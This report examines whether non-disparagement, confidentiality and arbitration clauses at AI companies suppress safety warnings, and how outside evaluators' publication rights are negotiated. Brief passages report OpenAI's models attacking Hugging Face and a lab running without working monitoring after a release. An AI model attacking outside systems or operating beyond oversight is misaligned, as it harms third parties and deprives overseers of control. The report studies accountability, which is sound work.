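Wynn-Williams took the dispute to a federal court in California on 25 June 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). She argued that the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She also relied on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration, even if they agreed to it before the dispute arose.

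Wynn-Williams's other argument was that she relied on two statements by Meta when she decided to publish. In 2018 the company announced that it would stop forcing staff to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 its board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct.

On 4 September a judge ruled that a former Facebook executive must arbitrate the dispute over publicity for her memoir. According to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*, the judge found that she had given up her right to a court challenge by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for over a year before suing. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether a company is bound by a public statement that it will not use a clause. It remains unclear whether former Google DeepMind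 staff can rely on a similar assurance from an executive.

The main arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026, but no decision was public by 4 December. On that date, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described the temporary order as still in force. The order had been made in five days and had by then lasted almost 21 months.

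Other employees may do better if they go to court first. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Pleading Standard Test for EFAA Arbitration Exception* describes a ruling of 10 November in favour of eight people dismissed by SpaceX after they circulated an open letter about its working environment. They sued, and SpaceX tried to move the case to arbitration. The appeals court held that their allegations of sexual harassment kept the entire case in court, including their retaliation claims, and that they did not first have to show that the harassment claims were legally sufficient. A safety researcher whose only complaint is that her company's tests are too weak could not use this route, because she is not alleging sexual harassment.

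### The tools a company can use

Companies tend to start with a lawyer's letter because it is cheap. The table lists enforcement tools roughly in the order a company might use them, although a company can skip any of them and most have only some available.

| Tool | How it works | Documented use at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's letter | Warns the speaker or publisher of a possible claim | Meta, to the publishers of *Careless People* and then to its author, 2025 |
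| Injunction, or a similar order from an arbitrator | Forbids further statements, with penalties for disobeying | Meta, 2025 |
| Fixed sum per breach | Saves the company from having to prove its loss | Meta has claimed $50,000 per breach; no award known |
| Withheld severance | The company stops or refuses payment | None known |
| Clawback | The company cancels or takes back equity or pay | OpenAI threatened it; no cancellation known |
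| Exclusion from tender offers | The holder keeps the equity but cannot sell it | OpenAI threatened it; no exclusion known |
| Non-renewal of a grant | The funder lets the money run out | None known |

If the speaker resists, the first three tools work only if a judge or an arbitrator agrees with the company, but it can use the others on its own. It can withhold money only while some is still unpaid, as Baltimore did with half of Ashley Overbey's settlement.

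The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against enforcement through clawbacks than through tender offers or grants. People who lost all their vested equity would know it, and after May 2024 they would have had good reason to tell a journalist. But a company can exclude someone from a tender offer through an eligibility rule that doesn't mention criticism, and a funder need not explain why it ended a grant.

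### When regulators penalise companies

Companies also face enforcement over the wording of these agreements, mainly from the SEC. The table lists some of the penalties the SEC has announced under Rule 21F-17.

| Company | Year | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor | 2015 | $130,000 | Witnesses in internal investigations needed the legal department's permission before discussing them outside |
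| Neustar, a technology company | 2016 | $180,000 | A non-disparagement clause covered statements to the SEC, and leavers who broke it could lose nearly all their severance |
| Brink's, a security company | 2022 | $400,000 | A confidentiality clause had no exception for the SEC and threatened staff with a fixed sum of $75,000 |
| Activision Blizzard, a video game company | 2023 | $35 million, including a separate charge about its disclosure controls | Leavers had to tell the company if the SEC asked them for information |
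| Monolith Resources, a private energy company | 2023 | $225,000 | Leavers gave up their right to a whistleblower award |
| D. E. Shaw, an investment firm | 2023 | $10 million | Staff agreements had no exception for the SEC, and leavers had to confirm that they had filed no complaints to get deferred pay |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, a broker | 2024 | $18 million | Clients who received settlements could not contact the SEC on their own initiative |

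The SEC penalised KBR even though it knew of no one whom the clause had stopped from reporting. D. E. Shaw's terms were the closest to OpenAI's because both required people to sign a document to receive pay connected with work they had already done.

The penalties are mostly small for companies of this size. D. E. Shaw's $10 million would be about 0.14% of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on its 2026 share buyback. None of the money compensates the people who signed. Other parts of a settlement may help them more, because the SEC can have a company rewrite its agreements and tell former staff that they are free to report, as KBR agreed to do.

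The National Labor Relations Board has also acted against Meta. Wynn-Williams cites a July 2024 decision that found a non-disparagement clause in a Meta separation agreement unlawful. She describes that clause as less restrictive than hers. The National Labor Relations Act does not cover supervisors, which may be why she stresses in her complaint that she needed executives' approval for hiring and budgets, even though she was a director.

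### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC's chair about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before sharing information with federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. They also objected that the non-disparagement clause made no exception for reports of securities violations. If the allegations were accurate, OpenAI's terms combined the faults that the SEC had penalised at KBR, Neustar and Monolith.

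The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every agreement containing a non-disclosure clause and tell current and former staff about their right to report, and to fine the company for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms did not address the complaint about consent, which concerned confidentiality.

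No penalty or settlement is publicly known. That doesn't show that the SEC rejected the complaint, because the agency investigates in private and can close a case without an announcement. The Post had obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May.

### Why a funder need not sue

The Philanthropy Roundtable review that Moody describes covered ten years of rulings and found that often only a state's attorney general can sue over the misuse of a charitable gift. A donor gave Dartmouth College $1.8 million to maintain its golf course. The college later closed the course and spent the remaining money on other things, and the donor's estate had no standing to object. The son of a man who had given Ohio State University $30 million also could not get a court to enforce the gift agreement.

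These cases were about how universities spent gifts, and none involved a promise not to criticise the donor. But a donor who attached such a promise to a charitable gift would probably meet the same obstacle. A company with a research contract could sue, but would have to show what the breach had cost it. For example, an AI company might pay a laboratory $400,000 a year, and a professor there might criticise the company in a newspaper without giving the 30 days' notice she had promised. The company would struggle to prove that it lost money because the article appeared in March instead of April.

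If the company lets the grant end, the laboratory loses $400,000 the next year. The company doesn't have to prove a breach, or even have a notice clause in the contract, since a funder normally has no duty to renew. It may have good reasons to stop, such as a smaller budget or disappointing results, and outsiders would find it hard to tell these from punishment.

Ending the grant also hurts the company, which loses research it presumably wanted and may find other academics more wary of its money. The company loses least when it can easily find another laboratory to do the same work, so professors who are easy to replace have the most reason to keep quiet.

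## Do these clauses suppress safety concerns?

A clause suppresses safety concerns if it causes a warning to reach the public later, in a weaker form, or not at all. A clause can be unfair without having this effect, for instance if the person who signs it has no warning to give. People may also keep quiet for reasons that would remain without the clause.

### Why silence is hard to count

Researchers have no record of warnings that people decide not to give. Meta's case against Wynn-Williams produced filings and rulings, but an engineer who drafts an article, rereads the exit agreement and deletes the draft leaves no such evidence.

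People who speak out are a poor guide to those who don't. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement although he thought refusing might cost him most of his family's wealth, and few people would do the same. In spring 2026 the whistleblower support group AIWI published 22 cases of insiders who had raised concerns about AI or large technology companies, but these include only people who were not deterred.

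The number of potential whistleblowers is also small. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder Karl Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems at AI companies. He thought that perhaps dozens might end up raising one outside their company. If a clause silenced three people out of thirty, the loss could be serious, but a statistical study would be unlikely to detect it.

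### What a leaver stands to lose

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company with $2 million in vested equity. She thinks there is a 5% chance the company would take it away if she criticised the company publicly. Her expected cost of speaking is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. If she also sees a 10% chance of a legal dispute that would cost her $150,000 even if she won, that adds $15,000.

The $100,000 is an average over many people in her position, most of whom would lose nothing while a few would lose all their equity. It understates the deterrent for anyone who cannot afford that loss. Suppose the equity is 85% of her wealth, roughly the share Kokotajlo reported. She would then have about $2.35 million, and about $353,000 if she lost the equity. Economists often model caution by assuming that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at every level of wealth. On that assumption, she would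 pay up to $213,000 to remove the 5% risk, before any legal fees.

| Chance she sees of losing the equity | Expected loss | What she would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $213,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $743,000 |
| 100% | $2 million | $2 million |

The last row applies to someone who is deciding whether to sign and believes a threat like OpenAI's. The threat is therefore strongest on the day the company asks for the signature.

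If the researcher would give up $50,000 to get her warning to the public, she would speak at a 1% risk and keep quiet at 5%. Her decision depends on the risk she perceives. OpenAI is not known to have cancelled anyone's vested units, so the true risk there may have been close to zero, but staff had no way of knowing that. The $50,000 is also only what the warning is worth to her, and it might be worth far more to everyone else, who do not share the risk.

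People do not always make this calculation. The former OpenAI employee at METR who had signed the exit agreement wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, as far as they could recall, financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They were fairly sure they had never considered that OpenAI could take back their equity, and they had since sold all of it. Kokotajlo knew the financial cost and accepted it. The calculation fits people who know about the threat and give in to it, and they have the least reason to say so publicly.

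### What happened when states limited the agreements

The best quantitative evidence comes from outside AI. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studies laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 and stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. The paper calls these contracts "broad NDAs" and includes non-disparagement clauses in the term because employers often combine the two.

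Their main analysis used about 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers from one to five stars. The researchers could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used survey answers from 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each of 15 industries. The estimates ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

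They then compared ratings before and after each law, in industries with many NDAs and industries with few, and in the three states and the rest of the country. Comparing industries within a state helps remove the effect of other measures introduced at the same time, such as new harassment training. Comparing the three states with the others removes the effect of nationwide trends in particular industries.

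In an industry where 60% of workers had signed NDAs, about the average, the laws lowered ratings by 0.16 stars, or nearly 5%. One-star reviews became 16% more common. Reviewers wrote about 8% more about the drawbacks of their jobs and no more about the advantages, and they mentioned harassment 22% more often. Sockin and colleagues think workers were reporting bad experiences more freely, since the laws gave employers no reason to behave worse. The final version appeared in a scientific journal as Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. Its figures are slightly larger, with ratings falling by about 6%, mostly among firms that already had low ones, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

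Among reviews of three stars or fewer, the laws also cut the share of reviewers who hid their job title by 23%. Job seekers have less trust in reviewers who hide such details, so the agreements seem to have prevented some criticism and made some of the rest less credible.

The study's only measure closely related to safety is government inspections that followed workers' health and safety complaints. These rose by an estimated 43%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The rise also came a year late, when workers had new reasons to complain because of Covid-19.

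The study's results probably indicate the direction of the effect at AI companies better than its size. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous and take a few minutes to write. The laws protected only disclosures about unlawful conduct, but many AI safety warnings concern lawful decisions. Sockin and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30% of the effect came from news coverage of NDAs, so a law or a company's change of policy may have less effect if few people hear about it.

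Pariss Athena described on a podcast the racism she had experienced as an intern at a large technology company. Almost immediately after the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down because she had signed an NDA and forgotten about it.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that after states weakened NDAs covering misconduct, news outlets published more articles about the affected companies, especially about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more. This is closer to the claim about AI because it concerns what reached the public through journalists. But the increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and plenty of existing coverage, a description that fits Google better than a young AI laboratory.

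*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, as we would expect if NDAs had been hiding dangers. The paper is an early draft, and it concerns dangers to workers, which a company has reason to fix once applicants know about them. Dangers to the public from an AI model might not deter applicants in the same way.

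California also limited secrecy in settlements of sexual harassment and assault claims, through its STAND Act. A policy brief from the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) at Stanford describes a "liberation effect" among survivors after the change. Under the old agreements, survivors had felt isolated, had trouble finding jobs and feared enforcement. Their personal experiences may be harder to keep quiet about than a technical worry over a model.

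### Clauses that no court would enforce

Many of the clauses at AI companies are probably unenforceable, at least in part. Research on noncompetes (promises not to work for a competitor) suggests that unenforceable clauses can still do harm. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used data on 11,500 American workers and found that people with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts do not enforce noncompetes. This is a correlation, and people who sign noncompetes may be more inclined to stay anyway.

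Mistaken beliefs about the law seem to be part of the explanation. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable, including their own. Telling some employees the truth changed what they believed and what they said they would do, but the noncompete remained a factor in whether they would take a new job. This suggests that a British employee who learns about section 43J, or hears an executive promise not to enforce a clause, may still hesitate to speak.

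The strongest evidence that such terms change behaviour comes from an experiment on noncompetes. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two competing finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied whether an offer included a noncompete. Removing it raised movement between the firms by 36 to 52%. Because assignment was random, differences between the recruiters cannot explain the result.

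A weak threat might be enough to stop someone from breaking a non-disparagement clause, because people who criticise a former employer usually gain nothing, whereas those who ignore a noncompete get a new job. But former employees can criticise a company anonymously, which makes a breach easier to hide than a job at a competitor, which nobody could keep secret for long.

### University research

There is less evidence from universities, and it is older. In the 1990s survey, 6% of academic life scientists admitted to delaying unwanted results. This is direct evidence of suppression, but the figure does not show whether the delays resulted from contracts or from hopes of another grant. No study appears to have measured the effect of requiring notice before criticism.

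The same deterrence calculation applies to grants. Suppose a professor's laboratory receives $400,000 a year from an AI company, and she thinks that criticising the company would make it 25 percentage points more likely to end the grant. Her expected cost is $100,000 in the first year, the same as for the departing employee with $2 million in equity. She would face this cost even without an advance-notice clause. The clause would increase her expected cost only if it made the company more likely to end the grant.

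### What AI staff say about their own silence

Piper called the exit agreement "a very clear reason" for the silence of former OpenAI staff, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The METR employee's account supports her more on the silence than on its cause. They wrote that they and many other researchers at AI companies had felt unable to share criticism honestly beyond a few people they trusted. They named three bigger causes than the clause: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people who annoy them, and a wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners.

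The clause still had some effect on this person, who wanted a reputation for honoring what they had signed, partly so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. A promise can therefore restrain a conscientious person who does not fear a penalty. The METR employee also had a professional reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models METR tests, which may have affected their silence and how they later explained it.

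Surveys of AI staff have mostly asked about raising concerns in general. In the 2025 interview, Koch gave interim results from AIWI's anonymous survey. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. Some 55% did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. AIWI found its respondents through its own network and an open call, so people already worried about these matters were probably more likely to answer.

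*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes some of the answers. One person believed that going to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". This is direct testimony that a contract kept someone from considering a warning, though it concerns confidentiality agreements rather than non-disparagement or advance-notice clauses, and US law protects many such reports whatever the contract says. Another respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, but not dismissal. Koch co-wrote the report, so it is not independent of his interview.

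AIWI has since started a second survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It covers barriers to speaking up, and AIWI has promised a report. The survey could help most by asking former employees whether they signed a non-disparagement clause, because researchers could then compare the answers of those who did with the answers of those who did not.

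### The people who spoke

Many AI staff have criticised the industry openly. According to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in March 2026. In July more than 1,200 people from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown in AI development.

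These letters are weaker evidence against the claim than their many signatures make them seem. Asking every company to slow down does not disparage any one of them, and a company would find it hard to punish hundreds of people for signing the same statement. An employee who says their own company's tests are poor has neither protection.

Comparing people who left OpenAI at about the same time is more useful. In *OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi listed seven safety researchers who had left in the six months or so before mid-May 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders and Ryan Lowe. At least four of them publicly criticised the company within weeks. On the day of Piper's first report, Leike wrote on X that safety had lost out to new products. Aschenbrenner said in June that OpenAI had dismissed him after he took security concerns to the board. Kokotajlo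 and Saunders signed that month's open letter.

Four of the seven criticised OpenAI, which is a high rate for any employer. But Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement, and Saunders signed the letter after OpenAI had started releasing people. Sutskever, the most senior of the seven, probably had a mutual agreement that the release did not cover. This pattern is consistent with the clause discouraging criticism, but seven people are too few to rule out chance, and those who said less may have had less to criticise.

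Anonymous warnings have become common. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised safety concerns through journalists. In April 2025, for example, insiders disclosed something much like what the engineer in the invented case wanted to publish. They revealed that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released.

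OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers nearly a year earlier, yet these people still hid their names. Something else must have deterred at least some of them, most obviously their confidentiality agreements and, for current staff, the risk of dismissal. AIWI's resource also describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen leaked information.

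Anonymity protects people who raise concerns but weakens their warnings, because a committee cannot question them and readers cannot judge how much they were in a position to know. Some warnings also leave out which company is involved. Koch said in the interview that at least one leading AI company had no working monitoring for three or four weeks after a major release because the system was broken, but he did not name the company. Its customers and regulators could therefore do very little about the failure.

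### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Confidentiality is the hardest cause of silence to separate from a non-disparagement clause, because the same people usually have both duties. If an engineer knows from internal documents that tests were unfinished, deleting the non-disparagement clause would not free them to say so. The clause makes a difference on its own when a critic relies on public information or gives an opinion.

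Such opinions can still be valuable. Anyone can read a company's published safety policy, but a person who worked under it can say whether the policy is serious without revealing anything secret. A clause that prevents this also makes other people's warnings less convincing. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees disclosed concerns after the death of Joshua Dean, a whistleblower at the company. Boeing's whistleblowers had each seen safety hazards but did not know of one another and could not put together a full account of the company's failings.

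Fear of harming their careers can deter people from raising safety concerns even when no contract restricts them. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the safety testing was inadequate, took his concerns to the board, and lost his place in the testing programme. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases, but AIWI says he received only about £10,000 in compensation and is still unemployed. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for internal whistleblowing channels.

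Some people stay quiet because they want to keep their influence. Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that some of them privately described a lax approach to safety and poor measures for containing a dangerous system. Many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their say in later decisions if they went public. People might also stay quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, or because they believe public criticism would help a less careful competitor.

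Unvested equity can be a larger deterrent than vested equity. If a current employee has $2 million still to vest and sees a 25% chance of dismissal for speaking out, the expected loss is $500,000, five times the expected loss of the leaver who sees a 5% risk. The company would not need a clawback. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa generally has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

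Most of the pressures on employees to stay quiet ease when they leave. Former employees can no longer lose a job, unvested equity or a visa that depends on the company. Their confidentiality and non-disparagement duties continue, and their fear of a bad reputation in a small industry may too. Non-disparagement clauses therefore probably explain more of the silence among former staff than among current staff. Former staff are also the people a journalist or legislator would most naturally ask, since they know the company and no longer work for it.

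### What came out after OpenAI's release

In May 2024, OpenAI released many former employees from their non-disparagement clauses at once, the closest the AI industry has come to an experiment on this question. If the clauses had been the main reason many specific warnings stayed private, some of those warnings should have become public over the following months.

The open letter appeared less than two weeks after the release memo. One of its thirteen signatories, Jacob Hilton, had been bound by the exit agreement. The letter did not reveal a specific safety failure.

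At the same time, Kokotajlo also told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and then confirmed it. This was concrete safety information, but Kokotajlo had refused to sign the clause, and his confidentiality agreement may well have covered the events. His disclosure gives some support for the claim that these clauses suppress safety concerns, because it shows that a former employee could know safety information and not yet have told the public.

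Saunders's testimony is the most likely example of information that the release made possible. In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have stolen its most advanced models because of weaknesses in its security. He had left the company in February, three months before the memo. If he signed the exit agreement, the clause may have delayed this warning. He may also have spoken in September because that was when the subcommittee asked him.

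No former OpenAI employee appears to have named a specific safety failure and said publicly that the clause alone had kept them from reporting it. This suggests that the clause did not suppress many such warnings. It may still have suppressed a few, since former employees had other reasons not to come forward after being released from it. Many were still bound by confidentiality, their knowledge of particular models was going out of date, and it would be embarrassing to admit having kept quiet about a danger for money.

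The agreements most clearly kept the public from learning about the agreements themselves. For about seven years, people who relied on former employees' judgement of OpenAI could not know which of those employees had promised never to criticise it.

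## Which contract terms would protect a company and leave room for safety warnings?

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies proposed terms of their own on 4 June 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of whom signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time and had previously worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

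The signatories argued that while governments have little oversight of AI companies, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. They wanted companies to accept four principles that would have left most confidentiality agreements in place.

| What the signatories asked for | What has changed |
|---|---|
| No agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and no loss of vested benefits for such criticism | OpenAI had promised much of this twelve days earlier. Anthropic adopted a version in October 2024. Google dropped its ban on criticism after employment for new hires in 2026 |
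| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to run one. No company appears to offer a channel to all three |
| Freedom for current and former staff to raise risks with the public, with trade secrets protected | Mostly true for people who have left OpenAI or Anthropic, less clearly so for current staff |
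| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No company appears to have promised this |

OpenAI pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline, but the company runs that hotline itself. The signatories wanted a channel that would still work if the company ignored a report.

### Objections to a right to warn

Companies have good reason to worry about the last request in the table, because the employee would decide whether "other processes have failed." An engineer who wrongly believed that managers had ignored a report could publish technical secrets, and the company could never make them secret again. The signatories accepted part of this objection, agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. The disagreement is therefore mainly about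 what counts as an adequate process and who judges it.

A leak can also increase the danger. If an employee tried to show that progress was too fast by revealing how a company had made its models improve faster, competitors could copy the method. But someone can often describe a danger without describing the method. Organisations that handle several companies' secrets also have procedures for limiting leaks. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it knows into six levels, from public information to information that only a few of its staff may see.

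Employees can also be wrong, and most see only part of a company's work. Outsiders whom the company lets in make mistakes too. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This is a good argument for letting a company check factual claims before publication. It is a weaker argument for letting the company block publication, because the company can correct a false alarm publicly, but the public can't object to a blocked warning it doesn't know about.

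Warnings are often best raised internally first, because a manager who hears on Monday that the tests are unfinished can still postpone Friday's release. A newspaper article the following month would come too late to do that. Staff will use internal channels more readily if they know they can go elsewhere when those channels fail. Andreas Kirsch's formal complaint to Google about his lifetime clause, for example, did not get it removed.

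### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies had to negotiate such terms in detail in autumn 2026, when they agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Evaluators, like employees, learn secrets that may also be evidence of danger.

A company can ask for three powers over an evaluator's report. A right to comment lets it read the draft and object, but the evaluator decides what to change. A right of redaction lets it remove specified confidential information but not change the conclusions. A right of approval lets it block the whole report.

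OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One excerpt required evaluators to submit publications for "review and approval in writing" and treated their own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is more worrying, because a company whose approval is required can reject criticism of itself as inaccurate.

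In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control in private talks, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

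Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

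On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They were not given access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

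Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends these limits by arguing that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That argument makes a weaker case for requiring approval for new evaluators, because redaction would protect the same information. Anthropic also said that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, but a right to comment would usually be enough to address that concern.

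### How redaction worked in practice

Two METR reports published on 5 November show that a company can have a right of redaction and still let evaluators publish unwelcome conclusions. METR began this work before Anthropic's new programme for evaluators, but under similar rules, and Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's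 early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR. He called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

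The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) had already argued, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, against relying on evaluators' private judgement. She says that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for auditors simply to verify companies' claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Her objection applies strongly to METR's report, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and other experts might have interpreted it differently.

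Redaction therefore allowed the warning to be published, but readers had to rely on METR's reputation. A former employee without such a reputation would lose more from the same redactions, because a claim that progress is dangerously fast, with the evidence withheld, is much less convincing from one engineer than from a known research organisation.

### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR and the AI research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI gets an advance copy and can request redactions. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted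 report. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would matter most if worrying behaviour appeared in a model that OpenAI never released, or in one its staff used for months before release.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a useful limit in Apollo's terms: OpenAI may not request a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable". If Apollo learns something from talking to employees, however, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip, but it gives the company a say over testimony from its own staff.

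Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If the engineer who knows about the unfinished tests is not on the approved list, going to Apollo would reveal their identity to OpenAI. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its terms allow more freedom to publish than the 2025 contract did, but they would not give a frightened employee a confidential way to raise concerns.

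### The American rule on health-record software

The United States has already limited such contracts in another industry. Makers of electronic health-record software used to put "gag clauses" in their contracts with hospitals and doctors. MGMA, an association of medical practice managers, says that these contracts barred many practices from raising concerns about the software with the government. Congress addressed this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and ONC, the federal office responsible for health technology, wrote the detailed rule in 2020. Developers must follow the rule to keep their software certified.

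Under the rule, set out in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, a developer may not restrict communication about six subjects:

- how usable the software is
- how well it works with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health records
- how someone has used the software

How much protection a speaker gets depends on who receives the information. If a nurse tells a government agency or a patient safety organisation about a hazard in the software, the developer can't restrict what she shares, including trade secrets. When she speaks to the public about the same six subjects, the developer keeps some control. It may protect its intellectual property, but only as far as necessary. It may also stop people from revealing parts of the software that users don't see, and limit how many screenshots they share. ONC's *The Communications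 Condition of Certification* (2022) gives the example of a blog post about a usability problem, which a developer generally can't prevent.

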